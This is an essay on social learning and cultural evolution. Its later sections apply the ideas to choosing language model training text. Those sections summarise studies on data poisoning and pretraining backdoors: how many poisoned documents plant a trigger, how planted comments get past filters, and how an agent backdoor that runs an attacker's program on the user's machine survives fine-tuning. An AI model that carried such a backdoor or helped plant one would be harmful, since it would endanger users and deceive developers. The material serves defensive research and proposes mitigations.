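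The runner-up, intergeneration, used the same formula. The winner, discountmachine, also discounted older information from other agents more heavily when payoffs changed quickly. It was the only finalist to estimate whether learning or exploiting would earn more in the future, and it spread its learning more evenly over an agent's life than the others. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine to use Innovate instead of Observe, it came last. In a direct contest, the rewritten version could establish itself against the original only when payoffs had at least a 50% chance of changing each round.

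Copying worked so well because an agent playing Exploit normally used the best behaviour it knew, so observers saw behaviour that had already been selected. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, for which the best of k independent draws is worth, on average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the mean. A demonstrator that knows two behaviours therefore shows one worth about 1.5 times the average, and one that knows five shows one worth about 2.3 times the average, while innovating yields only the average. These figures ignore any change since the demonstrator learned, but they show why a copier can benefit without being selective. This advantage outweighed a serious inefficiency. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

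When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly. If demonstrators choose at random among the behaviours they know, the behaviours a copier sees are on average no better than those it would find by innovating. The copier also makes copying errors and may see a behaviour it already knows.

Demonstrators filter out worse behaviours for their imitators only if they know more than one behaviour, can tell which is best, and have a reason to use it. These conditions often don't hold for text. People write about methods they have never tried or have given up, so a system that learns from text sees much more than the best methods the writers know.

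The winning strategies also depended on other agents to innovate. The better a strategy did in the tournament, the less a population tended to earn when every agent used it. If nobody innovates, copying errors are the only source of new behaviour. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, found that without such errors, average earnings fell as reliance on copying rose. Discountmachine still won the mixed contest without copying errors, because its rivals supplied the new behaviours.

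The tournament did not test rules for choosing whom to copy, because its agents could not tell one another apart. Miu's *Understanding Human Culture* (2017) describes a second tournament, in part of which agents could choose whom to copy by age, number of offspring or average lifetime earnings. Deffner and McElreath note that the best strategies copied agents that were both successful and young. Agents mostly learned just after birth or just after payoffs fell. Young agents were therefore more likely to have learned once conditions had settled, whereas many older ones had learned in the middle of a change. Researchers have since adapted the tournament for language models.

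### Following the majority

To follow a majority, a learner needs to see what several sources do, but not the results they get. Suppose there are two options and each source independently has a 60% chance of being right. With three sources, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do better if each source is right more than half the time.

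| Sources | Majority right if each source is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each source is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3, independent | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11, independent | 75% | 25% |
| 101, independent | 98% | 2% |
| 11 that all copied one source | 60% | 40% |

Majorities magnify whatever tendency their members have. If most people hold the same misconception, asking more of them makes a wrong answer more likely. With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong one.

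Partial copying lowers the majority's accuracy almost as much as complete copying. If six of the eleven sources copied the same person, that person's answer is always the majority, so the other five make no difference and accuracy stays at 60%. If the eleven split into groups of five, three and three, each copying a different person, any two groups can outvote the third. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, the same as for three independent sources.

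A learner therefore has to count independent sources, which is harder than counting demonstrators. Children and chimpanzees partly do this, since they are more likely to copy an action that three individuals each performed once than one that a single individual performed three times. Kendal and colleagues also cite evidence that people are sensitive to whether demonstrators got their information independently or from one another.

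Conformist bias, the tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its share of the population would suggest, can change a whole population. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues explain a model by Boyd and Richerson in which each learner sees three people. If a proportion p of the population has a variant, the proportion in the next generation is

p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D is the strength of the bias. When D is 0, copying is unbiased and nothing changes. When D is 1, everyone follows the majority of the three people they see. A right variant that starts at 60% then rises to about 90% in four generations, but one that starts at 40% falls to about 10%.

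This is why critics argue that conformity holds back good new ideas, which are rare when they first appear. If learners prefer to copy a variant because it has some advantage, the model adds Bp(1 − p), where B is the strength of that preference. When the effects of the two biases add, a rare variant spreads only if B is greater than D. Weak conformity can therefore allow good variants to spread while they are rare and help them once they are common.

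### How a majority forms from very little information

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible people who watch one another can form an uninformative majority. Suppose people choose between two options, one person after another. Each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

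If the first two people choose the same option, the third should choose it too, even if the third person's own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from the third person's choice, so the fourth is in the same position and chooses the same option. Everyone after that also ignores their own clue and follows the others, which is called an information cascade.

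A cascade starts once one option is two choices ahead. The first two people are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. The cascade is therefore right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. The chance that one has started by the tenth person is 97%. If 101 people voted on their clues without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right 98% of the time, compared with about 69% if they chose in turn and could see the earlier choices.

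Each person in this example uses the evidence honestly and as well as they can, but in doing so withholds information from everyone behind them. Kendal and colleagues suggest that cascades may help explain market crashes, panics and fake medical treatments. Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that a small amount of new public evidence can reverse a cascade, because cascades rest on so little information.

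Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They paid participants for correctly guessing which of two urns was in use. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the second held the reverse. Each participant privately saw one ball, then announced a guess that later participants could hear. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

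People do not always copy the choices made before theirs. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues note that economic experiments have found people giving their own information too much weight in some conditions. This makes them less accurate but helps the people who choose after them, because the earlier choices then carry more information.

### Which rules people actually use

People who copied the majority or the prestigious regardless of the consequences would often harm themselves. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues that more sophisticated strategies would probably displace such blind rules in the long run, though rules that used to work may fail in new situations. The experiments by Schultner and colleagues suggest that people can revise their rules within minutes.

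Their first experiment had 285 participants, who chose repeatedly between two coloured squares. One square paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants could also see what 100 earlier players had supposedly chosen, although a computer had generated those choices. Half of the participants saw a majority that favoured the better square, and the rest saw a majority that favoured the worse one. After 50 rounds, everyone chose between two new squares that were equally likely to pay out. On their first choice, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen a misleading one.

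When people saw other players' earnings instead of their choices, they used the information in much the same way. In a third experiment, participants saw both, but only one was a useful guide. When the two later conflicted, participants favoured the one that had been useful.

Schultner and colleagues explain these results with a single learning process. The learner gives each feature of an option, such as its colour or popularity, a weight that reflects how well that feature has predicted reward. After each choice, the weight changes by α(R − Q)x, where α is the learning rate, R the reward, Q the expected reward and x the value of the feature. For example, if the learner expects a reward of 0.5 from an option that 80% of others chose but receives 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight on popularity by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.04. This model fitted the participants' choices better than one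 in which each person had a fixed tendency to copy.

In simulations, the same process produced many of the familiar rules. As their environment changed faster, agents put less weight on the majority, age and past success, and more on current payoffs. They followed the majority more when a wrong choice could kill them. When agents that made the same choice had to share the reward, they relied less on every kind of social information.

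People also combine rules. Kendal and colleagues describe a study which found that a single group of adults used nine rules, and that they conformed only when the demonstrators largely agreed. Individuals also differ. In an experiment where people chose between a red and a blue technology, only some behaved as conformist theory predicted, and others appeared to ignore what anyone else did. Several research groups have found that people copy less than would maximise their earnings, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*.

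Trust in others can carry over to tasks where they have not shown any skill. In the fifth experiment by Schultner and colleagues, participants first learned that other people's choices were either a good or a bad guide to which coloured square was better. They then estimated how many items were on a screen, saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. Those who had seen reliable choices moved further towards the other person's estimate, with a median social influence score of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for those who had seen unreliable ones, although choosing the right square is no evidence of skill at counting.

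## How sources take advantage of learners that copy

Because trust carries over from one task to another, a dishonest person could earn a learner's trust with good advice on small matters and then give bad advice on an important one. Copying can also harm learners when nobody intends it, because some behaviours spread by harming the people who adopt them.

### Behaviour that spreads at its host's expense

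Richard McElreath modelled how parasitic behaviour spreads in *The Coevolutionary Romance of Social Learning and Parasitic Behavior* (2016). He calls a behaviour parasitic if it reduces the fitness of the animal that performs it and spreads further as a result. The behaviour has no aims of its own. Suppose one forager digs out of sight in a good spot while another digs all day beside the main path. The second brings home less food, but more young people see and copy that way of digging.

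Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book contains a model of conflict between genetic and cultural success. In it, people learn from teachers as well as parents, so a trait that helps someone become a teacher can spread even if teachers have fewer children. The way people learned was fixed in that model, but McElreath let it evolve alongside the behaviour, so a population full of harmful habits could become less inclined to copy.

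In his first model, learners are primitive and do not choose among sources. Parasitic behaviour can spread, but natural selection then favours animals that copy less. As copying declines, the behaviour has fewer learners to spread through and never becomes very important. The animals also lose some of the benefit of learning from one another.

An extension of Rogers' model, which is not McElreath's own, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let x be the proportion of copiers, and suppose that learners are m times as likely to copy someone with a parasitic variant as someone without it. Individual learners never adopt it. The proportion of the population with the parasitic variant then settles at

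(mx − 1) / (m − 1),

and the variant dies out if mx is below 1, just as a disease dies out when each case leads to less than one new case. With the numbers from *Model 18*, 83% of the population are copiers, so a variant with m = 1.5 would spread to half the population. Now suppose it leaves each carrier with a payoff of −0.5, compared with 1 for the right variant and 0 for an ordinary wrong one. Copiers do worse than individual learners, and their numbers fall until the two do equally well again. By then 69% of the population are copiers and only 6% have the parasitic variant.

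The harm stays small because learners can work out the skill alone instead of copying. If the skill were too hard for that, everyone would have to copy, x would stay at 1, and the parasitic variant would take over completely.

In McElreath's second model, learners can be strategic about whom they copy. Parasitic behaviour can still become common and greatly reduce its hosts' fitness, but it can also evolve into something that benefits them. The outcome depends on what it takes to attract learners.

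In a hypothetical fishing village, young people copy whichever family has the most fish hanging outside its house. An ordinary family catches ten fish a day, hangs up two for show and eats eight. A second family also catches ten, but hangs up five and eats five. Learners who copy the second family will eat less than if they had copied an ordinary one. Then a third family invents a better net, catches fifteen fish a day, hangs up six and eats nine. Everyone now copies the third family and eats better than before, even though each family wastes six fish a day on display.

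Both habits spread by attracting attention, and both use up food to do it. They differ in whether the extra fish on display come from a bigger catch or from the family's dinner. If a family needs at least five fish to get by, no family without the net can hang up more than five, so a display of six is good evidence of a net. It would not be evidence of a net if people could borrow fish for the day or hang up wooden ones.

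In McElreath's model, natural selection can favour susceptibility to parasitic behaviour because, once the net is there, a learner who is easily impressed by hanging fish does better than one who ignores them. He compares the risk of manipulation to the risk of catching a disease by breathing, since an animal can't avoid either without giving up something it needs. He also points out that any mind capable of sophisticated copying must have evolved in the presence of parasitic behaviour, and should therefore have some defences against it.

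The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis reserve the term "mind parasites" for certain systems of false belief that seem designed to spread regardless of what happens to the believers. They think people use the idea of cultural parasites too loosely. They reject the view that all culture consists of selfish agents, and they object to calling a custom a parasite merely because it is biologically maladaptive, since that would include the careers of contented professionals who have few children. Their main example of a mind parasite is the belief behind the witch hunts of early modern Europe. Courts that tortured suspects obtained confessions and the names of supposed accomplices, so each trial produced new evidence of witchcraft and new people to try. The belief could grow this way without anyone planning it.

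### Why a learner may still gain by accepting what it is taught

The families who copied the net also copied the wasteful display, and were still better off. Herbert Simon (1990) made a similar argument about whole societies in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*. He wanted to explain how altruism could survive natural selection. He defined altruism as behaviour that leads a person to have fewer children and other people to have more.

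Simon's explanation relies on docility, in the dictionary sense of being disposed to be taught. Docile people pick up skills that help them deal with the world. They also pick up manners, values and goals that win other people's support, which nobody survives for long without. But a docile person tends to believe what others want them to believe, so a society can teach them behaviour that benefits others at their expense. Simon calls this a tax on the benefits of docility.

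Let X be the number of children a person would have without any of this, d the number gained through docility, c the number lost through altruism, p the proportion of the population that is docile, and b the number of children that each altruist's behaviour adds to the population as a whole. The average numbers of children are

docile: X + d − c + bp

not docile: X + bp.

Everyone receives the benefit bp, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Docile people have more children whenever d is greater than c. If docility adds half a child on average and altruism takes away a fifth of one, docile people have 0.3 more children on average and their share of the population grows. Without d, altruists would always have c fewer children and would die out.

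A learner who accepted only the useful lessons would do better still, but Simon argues, much as Boyd and Richerson do, that people can't judge every lesson for themselves. Many people believe less cholesterol would be good for them without having read the medical research, and most could not judge it if they did. Guilt and shame make it even harder for people to refuse a lesson that leaves them worse off, since they may feel both even when they know a rule is not for their own good.

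Simon shows that for docile people to multiply as fast as possible, a society should tax them lightly while they are rare and more heavily as they become common. For example, suppose that an altruist who gives up c children enables the population to have 2√c more. The best tax is then c = p², provided this is less than d. It is 0.01 of a child when a tenth of the population is docile and 0.25 when half of it is. There is therefore more to gain from teaching people to make sacrifices when more of them accept what they are taught.

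Many of these taxes are tiny. One vote hardly ever changes the result of an election, but a society can teach people to vote anyway, with almost no loss of fitness to them. Other taxes are larger, and Simon includes the danger of assassination for people who have learned to want power.

The argument has limits, some of which Simon points out himself. Docile people would lose some of their advantage if others could pretend to behave properly without getting caught, and the tax would be hard to collect from learners who could tell perfectly which lessons were for their own good. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a paper by Thorbjørn Knudsen, examines another critical assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals. If what a society teaches is mostly wrong, d is small and there is little to tax.

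The condition d > c also does not specify who benefits from the tax. In Simon's account, other members of society benefit, and societies that teach useful altruism grow faster than those that don't. But the condition would still hold if a teacher or a priest kept the whole tax. A docile learner can be better off than one that refuses all teaching and still be worse off than it would have been with an honest teacher.

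### How far a dishonest source can reach

The damage a dishonest source can do depends heavily on how learners choose whom to copy. Suppose some sources are dishonest and all promote the same wrong variant, while the rest are honest and right.

If one source in a hundred is dishonest, a learner that copies at random adopts the wrong variant 1% of the time. Copying the sources that seem most successful (payoff bias) is far more dangerous if sources can fake success. If the dishonest source looks more successful than the other 99, a learner that compares all 100 will copy it every time.

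Comparing more sources makes a learner more likely to encounter one that fakes its results. If one source in a hundred is dishonest, a learner that compares ten at random has a 10% chance of including it, and one that compares fifty has a 50% chance. The extra comparisons would help if all the results were real. Prestige bias, the tendency to copy sources that others defer to, has the same weakness if a source can hire people to defer to it.

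A learner that follows the majority of eleven randomly drawn sources adopts the wrong variant only if at least six are dishonest. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong variant.

| Dishonest sources | Copy one at random | Copy whoever looks most successful | Follow the majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% | almost never |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 1% |
| 45% | 45% | 100% | 37% |

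The majority rule protects learners well when dishonest sources are rare. Even when a fifth of all sources are dishonest, they win the majority only about once in 85 attempts. The protection weakens quickly as their share approaches half.

These figures assume that each source is a different person. If one person can pose as many, the outcome depends on the share of identities that person controls. If one person in a hundred is dishonest and uses 25 identities, that person makes up about 20% of the apparent population, and learners rarely adopt the wrong variant. With 81 identities the share is 45%, and learners adopt the wrong variant 37% of the time. With about 150 identities, they adopt it three times in four.

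Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In a village where everyone knows everyone else, nobody can pretend to be 81 people, so the majority rule is fairly safe. It is much less safe where people can create a new identity in a few minutes, as on most websites that supply text for training language models.

A source can have the same effect without false identities by repeating itself. If a learner counts how often it hears an opinion, one person who repeats it 25 times counts as much as 25 people who each say it once. Children and chimpanzees partly avoid this by weighing the number of individuals as well as the number of actions.

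Learners could also copy only members of their own group, who may have less reason to deceive them. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* notes that people often prefer to learn from those who share their social identity, and that they lose useful information by ignoring outsiders. This preference protects them only if outsiders can't easily pass as members. A swindler who learns the right accent gains the group's trust, and its members may be less careful with him than with a stranger.

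### How people check their sources

The rules in the table don't use information about whether a source is honest or whether what it says makes sense, but people do. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues introduced the term epistemic vigilance for the ways people avoid being misled by others. People consider whether a source knows what it is talking about and whether it has a reason to lie. They also evaluate the content, mainly by whether it fits with what they already believe.

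Checking a claim's content has an advantage over counting how many sources make it, because a claim that conflicts with good evidence is no more plausible when 81 accounts repeat it. But content checks work only for listeners who know something about the subject. Burke's party didn't know how nardoo had to be prepared, so no method would have seemed implausible to them. Beginners have the most to gain from copying because they know little, which is also why they have to rely more on judging the source.

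Even very young children are somewhat selective about whom they copy. Joseph Henrich describes an experiment with German 14-month-olds in *The Secret of Our Success*, in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander reproduces in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019). The infants watched an adult who either confidently put shoes on his feet or seemed confused and put them on his hands. The adult then turned on an unfamiliar lamp with his head. Infants who had seen the confident adult tended to use their heads too, while those who had seen the confused one tended not to.

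The infants used competence at a familiar task to judge someone's competence at an unfamiliar one. This is sensible when they have no other evidence, though putting on shoes correctly is weak evidence of knowing how to use a lamp. It also gives no protection against someone competent but dishonest, who would put the shoes on correctly too.

Learners can detect some dishonesty by checking whether people act on what they say. In 2009 Henrich proposed that learners look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would seem harmful or wasteful to someone who did not hold the belief. Eating a mushroom, for example, is convincing evidence that a person thinks it is safe. Suppose one in five people who recommend a mushroom secretly believe it is poisonous. If 90% of the honest people would eat it in front of others, but only 5% of the liars would, then someone who eats it has only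 about a 1.4% chance of being a liar.

The display is evidence of sincerity because it makes lying more harmful to the source than telling the truth, but it doesn't show whether the belief is right. Burke and his companions ate nardoo every day, so anyone watching could have been sure that they believed it was safe, even though they were wrong.

Visible sacrifices can also help harmful beliefs spread. Suppose the followers of a belief fast for weeks or give away their property because of it. Onlookers see that the followers are sincere and become more likely to join, and the new members make their own sacrifices, which attract more onlookers. The sacrifice harms the believer and recruits others, so it meets McElreath's definition of parasitic behaviour. Using sacrifice as a test of sincerity can therefore help learners catch liars but make them more likely to copy people who sincerely hold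 harmful beliefs.

### Are people too easily led?

Psychologists disagree about how well these defences work. The strongest evidence of credulity comes from overimitation, the copying of steps that plainly serve no purpose. The cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi reviews this evidence in *Are humans 'wary learners'?*, an essay on Alberto Acerbi's book *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019). He describes experiments in which children copy useless actions, and a 2007 study in which Herrmann and colleagues compared children with other great apes. The children did no better than the apes on tasks about space and quantity, but they did much better on social tasks, largely because they copied the experimenters slavishly while the apes hardly copied at all.

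Copying useless steps can be reasonable, because a child can't always tell which steps are necessary. If an extra step takes ten seconds and leaving out a necessary one would ruin an hour's work, copying every doubtful step saves time on average as long as more than one in 360 is necessary. But a learner who follows this policy will also copy any small enough step that a demonstrator adds for his own benefit, which is Simon's tax on the scale of a single task.

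Acerbi argues that people are wary learners who copy far less, and far less blindly, than such experiments suggest. He draws on Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argue that people often refuse, with good reason, to copy an untrustworthy or unreliable source. He also criticizes the impression left by classic studies of conformity and obedience, such as Solomon Asch's, in which people went along with a group's wrong answers about the length of a line.

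Some of Acerbi's evidence comes from Mesoudi's experiments. Participants designed a virtual arrowhead over 30 hunts, and before each hunt they could either change the design themselves or copy another player, whose score they could see. On average they copied in only about 20% of hunts. Those who copied more got higher scores, and all of them could have earned more real money by copying the best player. In a later version, participants from mainland China copied about 30% of the time.

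By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same game, about 90% of participants who had someone better to copy did so at least once, and their scores rose to match the best player's. All participants had to work alone for the first 25 hunts and could copy only in the last five. By then the differences between players were obvious, whereas a player who can copy from the start may reasonably think that their own design just needs more time. Copying once transferred the whole design, so players had little reason to copy in every hunt. Mesoudi now thinks that the share of people who copied at least once may be a better measure than the share of hunts in which they copied.

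He also suggests that age explains part of the disagreement. The studies that found slavish copying used young children, and most of those that found too little copying used students. Among the Jenu Kuruba of south India, people have learned from others most of what they know about collecting honey by their early twenties, and afterwards copy only occasionally to keep that knowledge up to date. Japanese boatbuilders copy a master for six years before they introduce small changes of their own. People may start out credulous and become wary once they have skills to rely on.

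None of the experiments that Mesoudi discusses in detail tests exploitability well. In the arrowhead game the scores were real, so participants who ignored them rejected good information. The results do not show that they would also have rejected bad information from a clever liar.

Mesoudi expects wariness to vary with the subject. He thinks caution does harm with boats, violins and other things that are hard to understand by inspection, because it stops people from learning what they could never work out alone. He expects people to be more careful about matters of opinion and when someone might cheat them, which he says includes much of what they read on the internet. He notes that a badly built boat eventually sinks, whereas a person can hold a bad opinion indefinitely. Critical social learning cannot correct a mistake that nothing ever exposes, so in those cases a learner's main protection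 is the care it took before accepting the idea.

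## Choosing the text a language model is trained on

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next word, so correctly predicting a false sentence counts as much as correctly predicting a true one. Because the score doesn't indicate which sentences are false, either the developer has to choose the text carefully beforehand, or the model has to learn from the text itself which sources to believe.

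### Why prediction resembles unbiased copying

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model works through text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 1,000 web pages answer the same question in the same style, 700 with answer A and 300 with answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

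−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. The model learns to produce each answer as often as the pages do, just as a learner would who copied a page at random.

A language model learns from how many pages give each answer, regardless of who wrote them. Suppose 700 pages give answer A and 300 give answer B. If one publisher then puts B on another 700 pages, B's share rises from 30% to 59%. Chatbots also tend to favour the most probable answer, which turns unbiased copying into following the majority. A system that always picked the most probable answer would switch from always saying A to always saying B after the publisher's campaign.

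A model's output also depends on the surrounding text. If answer B appears mainly on badly spelled pages full of capital letters, the model learns to produce B after text of that kind and A elsewhere. Its output therefore reflects how common an answer is among texts like the one it is continuing, which can be very different from how common that answer is in the whole collection.

### What filters catch

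Developers discard most web text before training a language model on the rest. Their usual methods remove junk well, but none of them checks whether a claim is true.

| Method | What it deals with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sites | Publishers already known to be bad | New sites, and the same material on other sites |
| Rules about length, symbols and repetition | Spam, menus, broken text | False claims in normal prose |
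| Language filter | Text in the wrong language | False claims in the right one |
| Quality classifier | Text unlike the good examples it was trained on | Well-written falsehoods |
| Removal of duplicates | Identical or nearly identical documents | The same claim in different words |
| Source weighting | Too little influence for trusted sources | Errors in the trusted sources |

Source weighting means counting some sources more than once. If a site supplies 1% of the training text and the developer counts it five times, its share rises to nearly 5%. Anyone who can edit that site gains influence over the training text in the same proportion.

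In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text would get through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. They simulated adding comments to nearly 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use.

About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still had planted comments, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Planted comments would therefore reach the training data from about 0.13% of all pages, which is twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

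The filters removed most of the pages, but the planted text had little to do with it. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a false comment is more likely to get through if it appears under a good article. Removing duplicates made no difference, which is unsurprising when each comment is on a different page. Planted advertisements never got in, because the archive saves each page before its advertisements load.

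The estimate is rough because Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and some sites that display comments may block automated posting. Large AI companies may also collect and filter text differently.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under European Union sanctions, then filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on certain subjects, so agreement among Russian pages doesn't reflect what people there independently think. The same problem arises when sources copy one another, and a quality filter can't detect it.

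### Why a small percentage can still be dangerous

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. Researchers used to measure it as a percentage of the data, which made large models look safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount for an attacker to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was the wrong measure, because attacks need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed percentage of the data.

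The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, as is normal, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text and trained each combination three times. The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

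The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Suppose a developer could guarantee that no attacker controlled more than 0.001% of its training tokens. This would protect the smallest model, because an attacker could add only about 70 documents of the length used in the experiment, fewer than the number that failed. It would not protect the largest model, because an attacker could add more than 1,500, six times the number that succeeded.

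A likely explanation is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so however much clean text the developer adds, the model learns how to respond to the trigger from those documents alone. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage when the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. During fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

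False claims about familiar subjects compete with more text in the training data. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included small amounts of poisoned text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without the poisoned text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of test pairs. This rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, but only to 71.5% with 100 times as many. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, leaving a preference of about 54%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without poisoned text. At the highest dose, the smallest models kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

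### A backdoor that survives later training

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether their backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine, a more harmful behaviour than Souly and colleagues had used.

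After all the clean training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests containing the trigger for the 4-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% for the mid-sized one and 13.1% for the smallest. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt. Even that rate is serious for a product with many users, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

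The trigger in those tests was ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was instead a rare string in material the agent had to read, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%.

This experiment also used far more poisoned documents than the earlier one. Hu and colleagues say that 0.0005% is equivalent to 2,500 documents, which implies about 500,000 for 0.1%. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So there is good evidence that a backdoor planted in web text can reach a finished agent, but there isn't yet good evidence that 250 documents are enough to make an agent do something harmful.

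Fine-tuning removed the bias towards companies more thoroughly in larger models, whereas the agents' backdoor was stronger in larger models. The two experiments measured different things, so the contrast may not mean much. But we would expect it if fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour that appears in its examples, because clean examples never contain the trigger.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

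Filtering helps only if it catches nearly all the poisoned documents. If a filter removes 95% of 5,000 poisoned documents, 250 remain. Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from as well as the text itself. Developers could separate comments from the main article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders added later. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people post.

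Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues could not explain why it weakened faster in some cases than in others. Hu and colleagues think it more practical to check what an agent does, since it has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person's approval for risky operations.

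### Whether models learn which sources to believe

Learning that some sources are more reliable than others might protect a model. Two 2023 studies showed that this can happen on a small scale.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on conflicting news about 60 invented chatbots. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it answers in French. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

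When TechNews had been right about all 40, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the others. It did so for 100% when TechNews had been right 90% of the time, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two outlets were equally reliable. The model had learned which outlet to believe from their track records, although it only had to recall a description. Early attempts to get models to act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

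*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) tested whether a source's track record changes how much a model learns from its new text. The researchers marked each statement with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with answers elsewhere in the data. For example, a statement might say that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". Statements with the second tag always conflicted with the answers. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any answers to check them against. When asked about the new names, the model relied more on statements with the first tag.

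The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. However, when the researchers asked the model directly whom a name stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never encountered than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this exception.

In both experiments, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. That works if the rest is mostly true, but if a publisher can fill it with its own claims, the model would learn to trust that publisher by the same process.

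Web text usually reaches the model without any note of its source, so later researchers tried adding one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then using plain text for the last 10% so that the model also works without labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses did as well on tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not help in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that they can help if they are detailed enough.

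Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that on some tasks they make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is processing when the context gives it little information. These studies also measured how fast and how well models learned in general, and a model can learn faster from labels without giving less weight to text from bad websites.

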